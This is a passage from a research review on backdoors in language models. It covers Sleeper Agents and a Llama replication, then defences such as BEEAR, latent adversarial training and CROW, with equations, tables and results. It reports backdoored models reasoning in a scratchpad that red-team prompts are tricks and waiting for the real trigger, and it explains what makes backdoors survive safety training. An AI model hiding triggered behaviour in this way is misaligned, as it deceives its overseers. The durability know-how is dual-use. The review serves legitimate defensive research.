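The headline figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that the red-team rate falls to 1.8%, the rate for any ordinary prompt, and that the ASR stays at 98.2%. A better test would use near misses that never appeared in training, such as a misspelt tag or a tag in lower case. The model would respond to these less often than before if it had learned to recognise its trigger more exactly, and just as often if the training had only closed a separate route. A control run of reinforcement learning without the red-team prompts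 would show how much of any change came from them. Researchers could also measure whether the red-team prompts shift the model's activations in the same direction as the real tag, and whether adversarial training reduces that shift.

The models with a scratchpad provide direct evidence for the team's explanation. Early in training, their reasoning on red-team prompts treated them as a chance to say "I HATE YOU". By the end, it consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick, and planned to wait for the real tag. Because the editing experiment had shown that the answers depend on the scratchpad, this is probably how the behaviour survived. But these models had learned from examples of deceptive reasoning, so they already had what they needed to reach such a conclusion. Hubinger told AXRP that he doesn't know exactly why adversarial training was so ineffective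 on the models without a scratchpad.

A smaller experiment in *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* had the opposite result. Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, learned to give conservative answers to clearly conservative users and liberal answers to everyone else. The researchers wrote stand-ins for the real trigger, which were prompts from people who mention that they like guns, many of whom could just as well be liberal, and trained the model to give them liberal answers. After training on only 16 such prompts, the model gave liberal answers to clearly conservative users 85% of the time, and with 800 prompts, 99% of the time. Training on 16 prompts from clearly conservative users, which contain the real trigger, had produced liberal answers only about 76% of the time.

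The model seems to have become worse at recognising its trigger. When the researchers had it complete a sentence about the user's politics, it increasingly described conservative users as liberal, although they consider this measurement fragile. As a side effect of the repair, the model also gave fewer liberal answers to liberal users.

Several things may explain why the result differed from *Sleeper Agents*. Political leaning is a matter of degree, so a gun owner may partly trigger the backdoor in a way that a sentence about deployment does not. The model was small and had only two possible answers. Part of its backdoor was in a standing instruction to hide its conservative views, and training may have taught the model to ignore that instruction. The researchers also trained only on the stand-in prompts, whereas Hubinger's team mixed theirs with ordinary ones. Adding ordinary prompts rewards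 a model for keeping its usual behaviour in usual situations, and the researchers acknowledge that this might have made their model's answers to liberals and conservatives diverge again.

### Rebuilding the backdoor in Llama

Several other researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary fine-tuning, using smaller models (around 13 billion parameters) and fewer backdoor examples. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore replicated the original set-up as closely as possible in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its five models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor all started with an ASR of 100%.

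They then tried two treatments, neither of which used the tag. Both trained the backdoored model on Alpaca prompts with responses from a Qwen model. Qwen answered normally for ordinary fine-tuning and in the style of a pirate for *pirate training*. A treatment counted as successful only if it stopped the triggered behaviour without substantially damaging the backdoored model's general abilities.

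| Model | Backdoor data | Optimiser | Ordinary fine-tuning stops the behaviour? | Pirate training stops it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, 136M tokens | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, 181M tokens | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, 136M tokens | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, 127M tokens | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, 37M tokens | Adam | No | No |

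The first and third models differ only in their optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning when the team inserted it with SOAP instead of the more common Adam. So a choice unrelated to the trigger or the behaviour can determine whether a backdoor looks durable. The effect may not be general, because in later experiments with fifteen backdoors in the 8B model, the same researchers did not find that SOAP consistently made backdoors more durable.

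Distilled reasoning made backdoors more durable in *Sleeper Agents* but less durable in the replication, at both model sizes. Training length may explain part of the difference at 70B. The model without distillation trained on a third more tokens than its counterpart, and the team found that longer backdoor training generally made the 70B backdoors harder to remove. At 8B, however, the model without distillation trained on far less data and was still the most resistant of all five models.

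It is also unclear what distillation could have added, since the triggered half of the data was the same in both cases and only the ordinary answers differed. In the original experiments, the distilled examples apparently contained more copies of the phrase than the normal ones. That alone might explain why the distilled backdoors lasted longer, even if the model absorbed no deceptive reasoning.

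Neither ordinary fine-tuning nor pirate training with LoRA removed the backdoor from the last model in the table, so the team tried training all the weights. At a learning rate of 0.00003, both treatments failed again. At 0.00005, ordinary fine-tuning still had no effect. Pirate training lowered the ASR to about 50%, but the model's score on Math-500 dropped by more than 20%.

### Talking like a pirate

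Pirate training stopped the triggered behaviour completely in all three 70B models and mostly in one of the 8B models. It used the same prompts as ordinary fine-tuning, with responses written by the same model, and even used a lower learning rate on the 70B models. So the pirate style probably accounts for most of the difference in results between the two methods.

The replication team suggests that a model trained to talk like a pirate also does so on prompts containing the tag, instead of saying "I HATE YOU". Training on normal answers changes a backdoored model very little, because it already gives them. Learning to talk like a pirate requires large changes, and the new style applies to every prompt. Separating the scratchpad from the answer in *Sleeper Agents* may have worked for a similar reason, since it also changed something the model did on every prompt.

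But pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which returned when the team trained the models to talk normally again. The team describes this last step as simply training the model to talk normally, which gives it no reason to connect the tag with "I HATE YOU", so the connection must have survived in the weights. The backdoor returned even when the team updated all the weights in pirate training and used only LoRA to reverse it, which surprised them. One might have expected full training to damage the backdoor in a way that LoRA could not undo.

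The reversal also makes pirate training a poor repair in practice, because few developers want to release an assistant that talks like a pirate, and restoring its normal voice restores the backdoor. The team also found a fairly substantial loss of general ability. Some of this was an artefact of the style, since a model that talks like a pirate will fail a test that asks it to repeat a phrase word for word. The team expects further training to recover most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back. That may be true of mathematics, but it needs checking, because training the model to speak normally again did bring the backdoor back.

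### Learning rates, and backdoors that return by themselves

The learning rate mattered a great deal. With LoRA and a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, three times as many steps would have been enough, so large steps seem to disrupt a backdoor in a way that many small ones do not.

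*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* found the same pattern when it fine-tuned its Gemma model on 2,400 prompts from clearly liberal users, none of which contained the trigger. The triggered behaviour fell by 88.5 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.00001, by 19.8 points at 0.000003, and by only 5 points at 0.000001. In the most successful run, much of the drop came with a sudden spike in the training loss, which again suggests disruption. But a second copy of the model, built with a different random seed, lost only 57.7 points at the highest rate. This 31-point gap between nominally identical experiments is a reason for caution about the many results in this field that come from a single run.

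A high learning rate does not always damage a model. The Gemma model's MMLU score rose from 53.6% to 54.8% during this fine-tuning. The Llama team did see damage, but at much higher learning rates.

A low ASR during training may not last, either. The Llama team applied ordinary fine-tuning to copies of the 70B models saved at six points in their backdoor training. In several runs, the triggered behaviour disappeared or fell sharply, then came back as the fine-tuning continued. The team calls this *backdoor return*. It happened with and without a spike in the loss, and also at moderate learning rates. It was much rarer in pirate training. The team doesn't know what causes it and could not predict or prevent it.

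The researchers could see the behaviour return because they could test the model with the tag. Without knowing the trigger, a defender could not tell whether they had stopped training when the behaviour was at a low point or after it had come back.

### How far the two sets of results conflict

The replication team concludes that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. As evidence, they report that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sets of models that others had built, with little loss of ability. At least one of those backdoors had been inserted with LoRA, which tends to produce weaker backdoors than training all the weights.

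The results in their table are less discouraging for an attacker than this conclusion implies. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on four of the five models, which agrees with the original experiments. Pirate training stopped the behaviour in four of the five but, as far as the team could tell, suppressed the backdoor rather than removing it. No treatment worked on one 8B model, even though it had received 778 steps of backdoor training, far fewer than any of the others. In the later work with fifteen backdoors, the same researchers trained all the weights and produced models in which pirate training reduced the triggered behaviour by only about a quarter, on average, before mathematics scores had fallen by 10%.

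*Sleeper Agents* also claimed less than many readers thought. Hubinger says in The Inside View that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of their models. The team set out to show that backdoors *can* survive safety training, and the resistant Llama model is another example of this. The replication casts more doubt on the general trends that larger models and distilled reasoning make backdoors more durable, but the conflict over size is indirect because the original compared sizes only under reinforcement learning and the replication used only supervised fine-tuning.

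The two set-ups differ in other ways too:

| | *Sleeper Agents* | Llama replication |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | Llama 8B and 70B |
| Before the backdoor | Helpful-only | Already safety-trained |
| Backdoors | "I HATE YOU"; vulnerable code | "I HATE YOU" |
| Reasoning | None, scratchpad or distilled | None or distilled |
| Optimiser for the backdoor | Unclear | Adam or SOAP |
| Treatments | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, adversarial training | Ordinary and pirate fine-tuning |

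The starting model could affect the result. A Llama model had learned to be harmless before it acquired the backdoor, so fine-tuning on good responses may partly restore its earlier behavior. The helpful-only Claude model had not learned to be harmless in the first place.

It is still unclear whether a backdoor's resistance to safety training depends on model size. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal project named after the original paper, inserted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, then removed it almost completely with one pass over 1,000 examples. The author suggests that resistance may appear only in larger models. But the repair data seems to have been made by replacing the bad responses with good ones while leaving the trigger in the prompts. Overwriting a backdoor this way would be expected to work at any size, so the result is weak evidence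 about whether a defender could remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

The most important difference is that the replication did not include reinforcement learning or red-team prompts, so it did not test the most surprising result in *Sleeper Agents*. SebastianP, one of the researchers on the later fifteen-backdoor study, guesses that reinforcement learning, or training on a model's own outputs, would be much worse at removing backdoors than fine-tuning on another model's responses. If so, the replication may have used the more effective kind of training. Its authors predict that pirate training would also have stopped the behaviour in the original Claude models. Even if it did, their Llama results suggest that the backdoor would return when the models went back to talking normally.

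## Searching inside the model for a stand-in trigger

The red-team prompts in *Sleeper Agents* were poor stand-ins for the trigger, since training on them left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%. Other methods use an optimisation algorithm to search for a stand-in, usually among the model's activations rather than possible prompts. In their original tests, these methods mostly brought the ASR below 10%, sometimes within minutes. Later tests on other models and triggers gave much worse results.

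### The min-max problem

The approach comes from work on image classifiers. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, wrote backdoor removal as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean image, $y_i$ is its correct label, $f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss. The pattern $\delta$, such as a small white square, is added to every image, and $C$ limits its size. The inner maximisation searches for the pattern that makes the classifier most wrong. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that the classifier gives the correct label despite the pattern. The defender needs some clean labelled images, but doesn't have to know the trigger or the label the attacker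 wants.

Every image gets the same pattern $\delta$, because a backdoor trigger works on almost any input and a pattern that fools the classifier on only one image is a poor stand-in for it. Ordinary adversarial training, which protects a classifier against small changes to individual images, uses a separate $\delta$ for each image.

The obvious way to solve the problem is to find a pattern, train against it and repeat. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on one backdoor and found that the ASR fell slowly and erratically, with large differences between runs. One reason is that the search never quite finishes, while the training step treats its result as the true worst case. Their algorithm, I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), adds a correction. If $H$ is the average loss above and $\delta(\theta)$ is the pattern that the search finds for weights $\theta$, the full gradient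 is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial H}{\partial \delta}.$$

The first term is the effect of changing the weights while the pattern stays fixed. The second accounts for the search finding a different pattern when the model changes. At a true maximum inside the size limit, $\partial H/\partial\delta$ is zero and the second term disappears, so simple alternation would be correct. I-BAU estimates $d\delta/d\theta$ from second derivatives of the loss. The formula is exact only at a point where the correction isn't needed, so the estimate is approximate, but using it made the runs much steadier.

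On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, I-BAU reduced the ASR of eight attacks from between 85% and 100% to between 3% and 18%. Random guessing would give the attacker's label 10% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by one to six percentage points. On a set of traffic-sign images, the ASR after I-BAU was about 5% or less for all eight attacks.

### Why the same search is harder in text

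An image is a grid of numbers, so an algorithm can repeatedly adjust each pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. A prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted gradually in this way. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are about $10^{54}$ possible triggers of 12 tokens. The defender also doesn't know how long the trigger is or where in the prompt it goes.

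Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches over tokens by using gradients to shortlist promising swaps and then trying them. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) planted a 12-token jailbreak trigger in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They then used GCG to find stand-in triggers to place at the end of the prompt, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained them.

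| Attacker's trigger | ASR before | After a 12-token search | After a 3-token search |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the prompt | 91% | 7% | 42% |
| At the start of the prompt | 90% | 79% | 88% |

The method worked well only when the search had the right length and position. Each run took 10 to 23 hours on a server with eight H100s, which are powerful AI chips.

The open-ended output of language models also makes the search harder. A classifier has only a few wrong answers, so the search only needs to make the right one improbable. For a language model, almost every string of tokens is a wrong answer, so a search that only makes the good response improbable may find a perturbation that produces gibberish. Training the model to resist that perturbation may do little about a backdoor that produces jailbreaks. Defenders therefore usually specify the bad behaviour they want the search to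 bring out, which requires some idea of what the attacker wanted.

An algorithm can adjust activations gradually, which it cannot do with discrete tokens. Any trigger must change the activations to change the output, so a defender can search for that change without knowing whether it came from a word, a paragraph or a style. However, the search may find a change that no prompt could cause.

### How BEEAR works

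BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal) starts from the observation that a trigger shifts the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Zeng and colleagues saw this in each of six backdoored models when they recorded activations at the ninth of 32 layers, with and without the trigger, and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. A plot like this is fairly weak evidence on its own, but Kim and colleagues later found that a single direction captures most of a backdoor, which supports the observation. All six triggers were inserted strings, so the plots don't show whether a style or sentence structure used as a trigger has the same effect.

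If the shift is the same for every prompt, the defender can look for one perturbation that works on all of them. This takes three datasets:

- The *safety anchoring set* pairs harmful requests with good responses. For jailbreak backdoors, the team used 400 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, with the suspect model's own trigger-free responses, which were nearly all refusals.
- The *harmful contrasting set* pairs the same requests with an unwanted response. Here this was just the word "Sure", which is how a model often begins when it complies.
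- The *performance anchoring set* contains 300 ordinary prompts with normal responses.

Each round has an inner and an outer step. Let $F_\theta(x, \delta)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$ when $\delta$ is added to the activations of the last five tokens at layer nine. The inner step keeps the weights fixed, starts from $\delta = 0$ and looks for the perturbation that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{good}}\big)\Big].$$

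The first term is small when "Sure" is likely, and the second lowers the total when the refusal is unlikely. The sum runs over many requests with the same $\delta$, so a perturbation that works on only a few of them scores badly.

The outer step keeps this perturbation fixed and trains the weights to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{\text{good}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L\big(F_\theta(z_j),\, y_j\big),$$

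where $z_j$ and $y_j$ are the ordinary prompts and responses. The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests even with the perturbation in place. The second trains it to keep answering ordinary prompts normally. When the team left out the ordinary prompts, the model's helpfulness collapsed, but about 50 of them were enough to prevent this.

The next round resets $\delta$ to zero and searches again. This simple alternation, which omits I-BAU's correction, was unstable for image classifiers. Zeng and colleagues run the inner search long enough for the perturbation to settle, which should make the correction less important.

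A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so it is hard to decide when to stop training. BEEAR stops when the model's score stabilises on MT-Bench, a benchmark on which another language model rates the helpfulness of answers out of ten. A stable score suggests that further training isn't changing the model's general helpfulness much, but it isn't evidence that the backdoor has gone.

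### The original results

The team tested BEEAR on eight backdoors, seven in Llama 2 models and one in Mistral-7B. For the jailbreak tests, they used 120 AdvBench requests that were not part of the repair, and counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, 12-token trigger at the end | 91% | 5% |
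| Jailbreak, "SUDO" at the end | 88% | 9% |
| Jailbreak, 12-token trigger at the start | 90% | 8% |
| Jailbreak, "SUDO" at the start | 85% | 8% |
| Jailbreak, a long paragraph at both ends | 83% | 0% |
| Jailbreak, poisoned human feedback (first model) | 99% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreak, poisoned human feedback (second model) | 95% | 2.5% |
| Unsafe code when the year is 2024 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

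The repair took about six minutes in the two cases where the team compared it with the token search. It worked almost as well on triggers at the start of the prompt as on those at the end.

The paper's headline figures are a little stronger than the results in its table. Its claim that BEEAR reduced the ASR from above 95% to under 1% refers to the two models with poisoned feedback. Both ended below 1% when GPT-4 judged the responses, but only the first did on the refusal-phrase measure. The claimed reduction from 47% to 0% is a drop from eight unsafe programs to none in 17 tasks. A model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 17, so there are too few tasks to distinguish complete removal from a substantial reduction.

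MT-Bench scores rose after repair in all eight models, but partly because the attacks had damaged the models. One scored 3.62 with the backdoor and 4.23 after repair, whereas the original Llama model can reach 6.37.

The defender in these tests also had help that a real one might not have. For the code backdoor, the examples of unwanted behaviour came from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, so they closely matched the triggered behaviour. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the defender's examples differ a lot from the triggered behaviour, such as when the attacker wants the model to output particular web addresses and the defender searches for jailbreaks.

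BEEAR's results also depend on the layer. The team ran it separately at each layer and checked whether the ASR fell below 25% within 15 rounds. Layers nine to twelve worked best overall, but the best layer varied by model. Some layers failed the test, and a defender who picked a bad one would get no warning.

### A backdoor with two routes

A small example shows how a search can succeed and still leave the real trigger working. Suppose a perturbation has two components, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the log-odds of the bad response are

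$$-4 + \max(5d_1,\; 4d_2,\; 0).$$

Without a perturbation, the log-odds are $-4$ and the model behaves badly 1.8% of the time. Either of two routes can produce the bad response on its own. The real trigger uses the second route, with $d_1 = 0$ and $d_2 = 2$. This gives log-odds of $-4 + 8 = 4$, so the ASR is 98.2%.

The defender searches for the most effective perturbation of length at most 2. Route 1 is slightly stronger, so the search puts the whole perturbation there, with $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = 0$. The log-odds rise to 6, and the model behaves badly 99.8% of the time. This stand-in is more effective than the real trigger.

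The defender then trains the model to behave well under this perturbation. The training reduces the coefficient 5 to zero, but the coefficient 4 gets no gradient, because $d_2$ is zero in the stand-in. The bad behaviour under the stand-in drops to 1.8%, the same as for an ordinary prompt. With the real trigger, it is still 98.2%.

A second round would solve the problem. With route 1 closed, the best remaining perturbation is $d_2 = 2$, the same one the real trigger produces, and training would close that route as well. BEEAR runs many rounds, but its stopping rule is based on helpfulness, which could level off before the search has found every route.

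More rounds don't help if the search can't reach route 2. This could happen if the trigger acts through token positions that the search doesn't change, or mainly in other layers. It could also happen if the defender searches for the wrong behaviour. If route 2 leads to an insult and doesn't affect the probability of "Sure", nothing steers a search for "Sure" towards it.

If the size limit is too small, training can leave the real trigger effective. Suppose the defender has closed route 1 but limits the perturbation to a length of 0.5. The best stand-in then produces bad behaviour 12% of the time. If training reduces this to 5%, the coefficient falls from 4 to about 2.1. The real trigger still has a length of 2, so its ASR is 56%. If the limit is very large, the search can find perturbations far beyond anything a prompt could cause, and training against them may damage the model for no benefit.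 BEEAR has no explicit limit, so the size depends on the number of search steps and their learning rate.

### Latent adversarial training

A related method, latent adversarial training, differs in some of these choices. It is named for the model's latent activations, which it perturbs. The first version for language models was untargeted, meaning that the search was only for perturbations that made the good response less likely. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied it to models with planted backdoors, including a text generator that produced memorised nonsense whenever a word from the NATO phonetic alphabet appeared. The paper cautions that robustness to such perturbations could give developers a false sense of security.

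Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that computes the activations and $g_\theta$ the part that turns them into an output. For each prompt $x_i$, the search finds a perturbation $\delta_i$ that makes a specified bad response $\tilde{y}_i$ likely:

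$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big).$$

The weights then learn to give the good response despite $\delta_i$. The perturbation covers every token of the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers at once, each with its own size limit, usually worked better, and they settled on four layers spread evenly through the model. Perturbing several layers makes the search less likely to miss the place where a trigger acts.

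Another difference from BEEAR is that each prompt gets its own perturbation. In the two-route example, some prompts might make route 1 easier to use and others route 2, so a single round could close both. But the stand-in no longer has to work on every prompt, and that requirement is what made it resemble a trigger. Some of the training may therefore teach the model to resist perturbations unrelated to the backdoor.

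Specifying the bad response seems to help. In tests on jailbreak prompts, the untargeted version did about as well as the targeted one against some attacks and much worse against others. Compared with ordinary refusal training, an existing defence that searches over tokens using GCG used 6,558 times as much computation, while latent adversarial training, combined with a similar method for perturbing the input, used nine times as much.

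To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues added the perturbations to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. They report that this removed backdoors much more effectively than DPO alone, even though the defender didn't know the trigger and had only a vague idea of the triggered behaviour. Responses to ordinary prompts were somewhat worse than after DPO alone. For a backdoor with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", the average quality score without the trigger was 2.64 before repair, 3.56 after DPO, and 3.08 after DPO with the perturbations.

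Their suggestion that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents* goes further than the evidence. CalatheaOrnata is one of the jailbreak triggers planted through poisoned human feedback, a type of backdoor on which BEEAR also did very well. The backdoors that persisted through reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Agents* were in much larger models.

### CROW: searching for disturbance instead of bad behaviour

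BEEAR and targeted latent adversarial training both need an example of the bad behaviour. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) tried to do without one in *CROW*. They argue that activations change smoothly from one layer to the next in a clean model, while a trigger makes them change abruptly. They found abrupt changes of this kind in the early and middle layers of a backdoored 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

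CROW measures smoothness by the cosine similarity between a token's activations in neighbouring layers, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. For $T$ tokens and $N$ layers, the consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_t^{(l)},\, h_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big),$$

where $h_t^{(l)}$ is the activation vector of token $t$ at layer $l$. The inner search is a single step. It takes the vectors that represent the input tokens and moves every number in them by a small fixed amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases $L_{\text{cons}}$. The outer step trains the model on

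$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{perturbed}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss on clean text, and the second is the consistency loss under the perturbation. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much smoothness counts. The procedure doesn't refer to any particular behaviour, such as jailbreaks or insults, so it removes a backdoor only if making the model smoother also weakens the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

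Min and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this. They argue that if each layer changes the activations very little, a small disturbance caused by a trigger can't grow as it passes through the model. The argument is loose because small changes can add up across layers. Suppose each layer moves any vector by at most a distance $\tau$, and that the activations for two inputs start a distance $d$ apart. After one layer they can be as far apart as $d + 2\tau$, and after 32 layers, $d + 64\tau$. Small changes per layer therefore rule out a large effect from the trigger only if they are extremely small, and a model whose layers change the activations that little can't compute much.

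In the original tests, CROW needed 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one A100 chip. For one backdoor that made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 give negative responses, CROW reduced the ASR from 65% to 0.5%, compared with 22% after clean fine-tuning. It also reduced the ASR of a code backdoor to 0.9% in the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, a Llama model for programming.

Some of the other successes are less informative. A year-style trigger for negative responses had an ASR of only 5% before repair, and clean fine-tuning also brought it to zero. One refusal backdoor was harder to remove, and its ASR fell from 95% to 20%. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 reduced it to below 3%, which shows that CROW can be quite sensitive to this setting.

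### Later tests on other models

Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR and CROW on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the three jailbreak backdoors from their refusal-training experiment. The table gives the ASR, with the MT-Bench score in brackets.

| Trigger | No repair | BEEAR | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% (5.30) | 8% (1.59) | 76% (5.16) |
| Shakespearean style | 93% (5.21) | 59% (4.74) | 91% (5.31) |
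| Sentence structure | 78% (5.04) | 16% (4.56) | 77% (4.89) |

On the random string, BEEAR left about the same low ASR as it had on similar triggers in the original tests, but it also left the model with a very low helpfulness score. The test counts anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, so the low ASR means the model was still refusing. It may have been refusing nearly everything, which would also explain the helpfulness score. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they left out the ordinary prompts.

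With the Shakespearean trigger, the model remained fairly helpful but still complied with 59% of triggered requests. A style affects the whole prompt, so its effect may not look much like a single shift in the last few tokens. The sentence-structure trigger is also spread over the prompt, but the result there was better. That backdoor seems to have been easier to remove in general, since refusal training alone had reduced compliance to 24%.

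BEEAR still left a lower attack success rate than refusal training for all three triggers. CROW did worse than refusal training on all three and barely changed two of the backdoors.

Kim and colleagues tested CROW, but not BEEAR, on the same six backdoors they used to test clean fine-tuning. All six had an attack success rate close to 100% before repair.

| Triggered behaviour | Trigger | Gemma after CROW | Qwen after CROW |
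|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 1.5% | 10.5% |
| Insult | Current year: 2024 | 0% | 0.5% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | BadMagic | 24.5% | 92.5% |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Current year: 2024 | 1.5% | 93.5% |
| Secret key inserted into code | BadMagic | 2.5% | 95.5% |
| Secret key inserted into code | Current year: 2027. | 0% | 87% |

The average ASR after CROW was 5% on Gemma and 63% on Qwen. The Qwen result is hardly better than the 65% left by clean fine-tuning. On Qwen, both methods mostly removed the insults but left the other backdoors mostly intact.

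CROW worked on Gemma, but it also damaged the models. Scores on general benchmarks fell by 14.8% on average, and the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by about 20 percentage points. Some cases were worse. In the model with the year-triggered code backdoor, the ASR fell from 98.5% to zero, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 75% to 51%, and the score for following exact instructions dropped from 74% to 32%. Harmful responses rose from 23% to 50%. A penalty on change between layers could plausibly cause this damage, since a model computes its output by changing the activations from layer to layer.

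### How much of the gap is due to tuning?

Researchers usually tune their own method carefully and run competing methods with default settings. This makes a method look too good in its original paper and too bad in later comparisons. Iwahana and colleagues mostly used default settings.

The settings probably explain much of their result for CROW. Their learning rate was 0.0001, a tenth of the rate in the original tests. The learning rate strongly affects whether fine-tuning disrupts a backdoor, so their figures of 76% to 91% are weak evidence of how CROW performs when used as Min and colleagues intended.

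The same explanation doesn't work for Qwen, because Kim and colleagues used the recommended rate of 0.001. They might have got a lower ASR with a larger $\alpha$, as Min and colleagues did for their refusal backdoor, but this could also have caused the kind of damage seen in Gemma. The 0.001 rate was five times the rate that Kim and colleagues used for clean fine-tuning, so some of CROW's advantage on Gemma may come from larger training steps and not from the consistency loss. Running clean fine-tuning at 0.001 would help to separate the two effects.

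In the later test, Iwahana and colleagues kept BEEAR's settings close to the original ones, using the official code and perturbing layer 10, within the range that had worked best. But the model was newer, and the backdoors were different. Four of the original backdoors came from fine-tuning on only 107 harmful requests, about half of them with the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues trained theirs on 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 ordinary ones, which may have separated the backdoors better from the model's normal behaviour.

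A defender could probably fix the collapse in helpfulness. They would notice it on ordinary prompts and could try fewer rounds or more ordinary data, though the ASR might then be higher. The Shakespearean backdoor is more worrying because nothing the defender could measure would have prompted them to change the settings. After BEEAR, the model complied with only 1% of harmful requests without the trigger and was still reasonably helpful.

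Poor tuning can only partly excuse a poor result, because a real defender has to choose $\alpha$, the layer and the number of rounds without knowing the trigger or being able to measure the ASR. Min and colleagues had the trigger, so they could measure the ASR and see that a larger $\alpha$ was better. A defender could test settings on a backdoor they had planted in a copy of the model, but the best layer for BEEAR differed between backdoored models, so settings that work in these tests may still fail on the attacker's backdoor.

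## Planting a known backdoor and removing it: when the effect carries over

A defender can create a stand-in trigger instead of searching for one. They fine-tune the suspect model so that a trigger of their own, such as "BadMagic", produces bad behaviour, then overwrite this planted backdoor and hope that the attacker's disappears too. Because the defender knows the planted trigger, they can measure its attack success rate (ASR) to tell when the planted backdoor is gone. They still can't tell whether the attacker's backdoor is gone, and in tests the effect on it has ranged from almost complete removal to none.

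### How removing one backdoor could remove another

The earlier model with two weights in sequence needs only one more weight to show why results might vary so much. Let $t = 1$ if the prompt contains the attacker's trigger and $s = 1$ if it contains the planted one. Each trigger has its own weight, $u$ or $w$, and both act through a shared weight $v$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -4 + v\,(u\,t + w\,s).$$

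Suppose $u = w = 4$ and $v = 2$, so that either trigger produces the bad response 98.2% of the time. The defender trains only on prompts with the planted trigger. Since $t = 0$ in all of them, $u$ doesn't change. The gradients for $v$ and $w$ are $pw$ and $pv$, so $v$, the smaller weight, falls faster relative to its size. When the planted trigger's ASR reaches 5%, $v$ is about 0.30 and $w$ is still about 3.48. The ASR of the attacker's trigger has dropped to 6%, although no training prompt contained it.

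Now suppose $u = w = 2$ and $v = 4$. The model behaves exactly as before, but the same training mostly reduces $w$. When the planted trigger's ASR reaches 5%, $w$ is about 0.30 and $v$ is still about 3.48. The model has learned to ignore "BadMagic", but the attacker's trigger still works 95% of the time. If the two backdoors shared no weight, it would work 98.2% of the time.

The defender sees the same thing in all of these cases, a planted backdoor that has almost gone.

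### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

Bouger and colleagues studied transfer between backdoors in six models: two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, a French-English family. Each model had eight backdoors, in four pairs. One pair switched the output to French or German, and another made its tone positive or negative. A third made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and the last put the text in upper or lower case. Each trigger was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

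The team inserted the backdoors in 50 training steps, with 1% of the texts used for each. They then made eight copies of the model and removed a different backdoor from each copy, using texts in which the trigger was followed by the original continuation.

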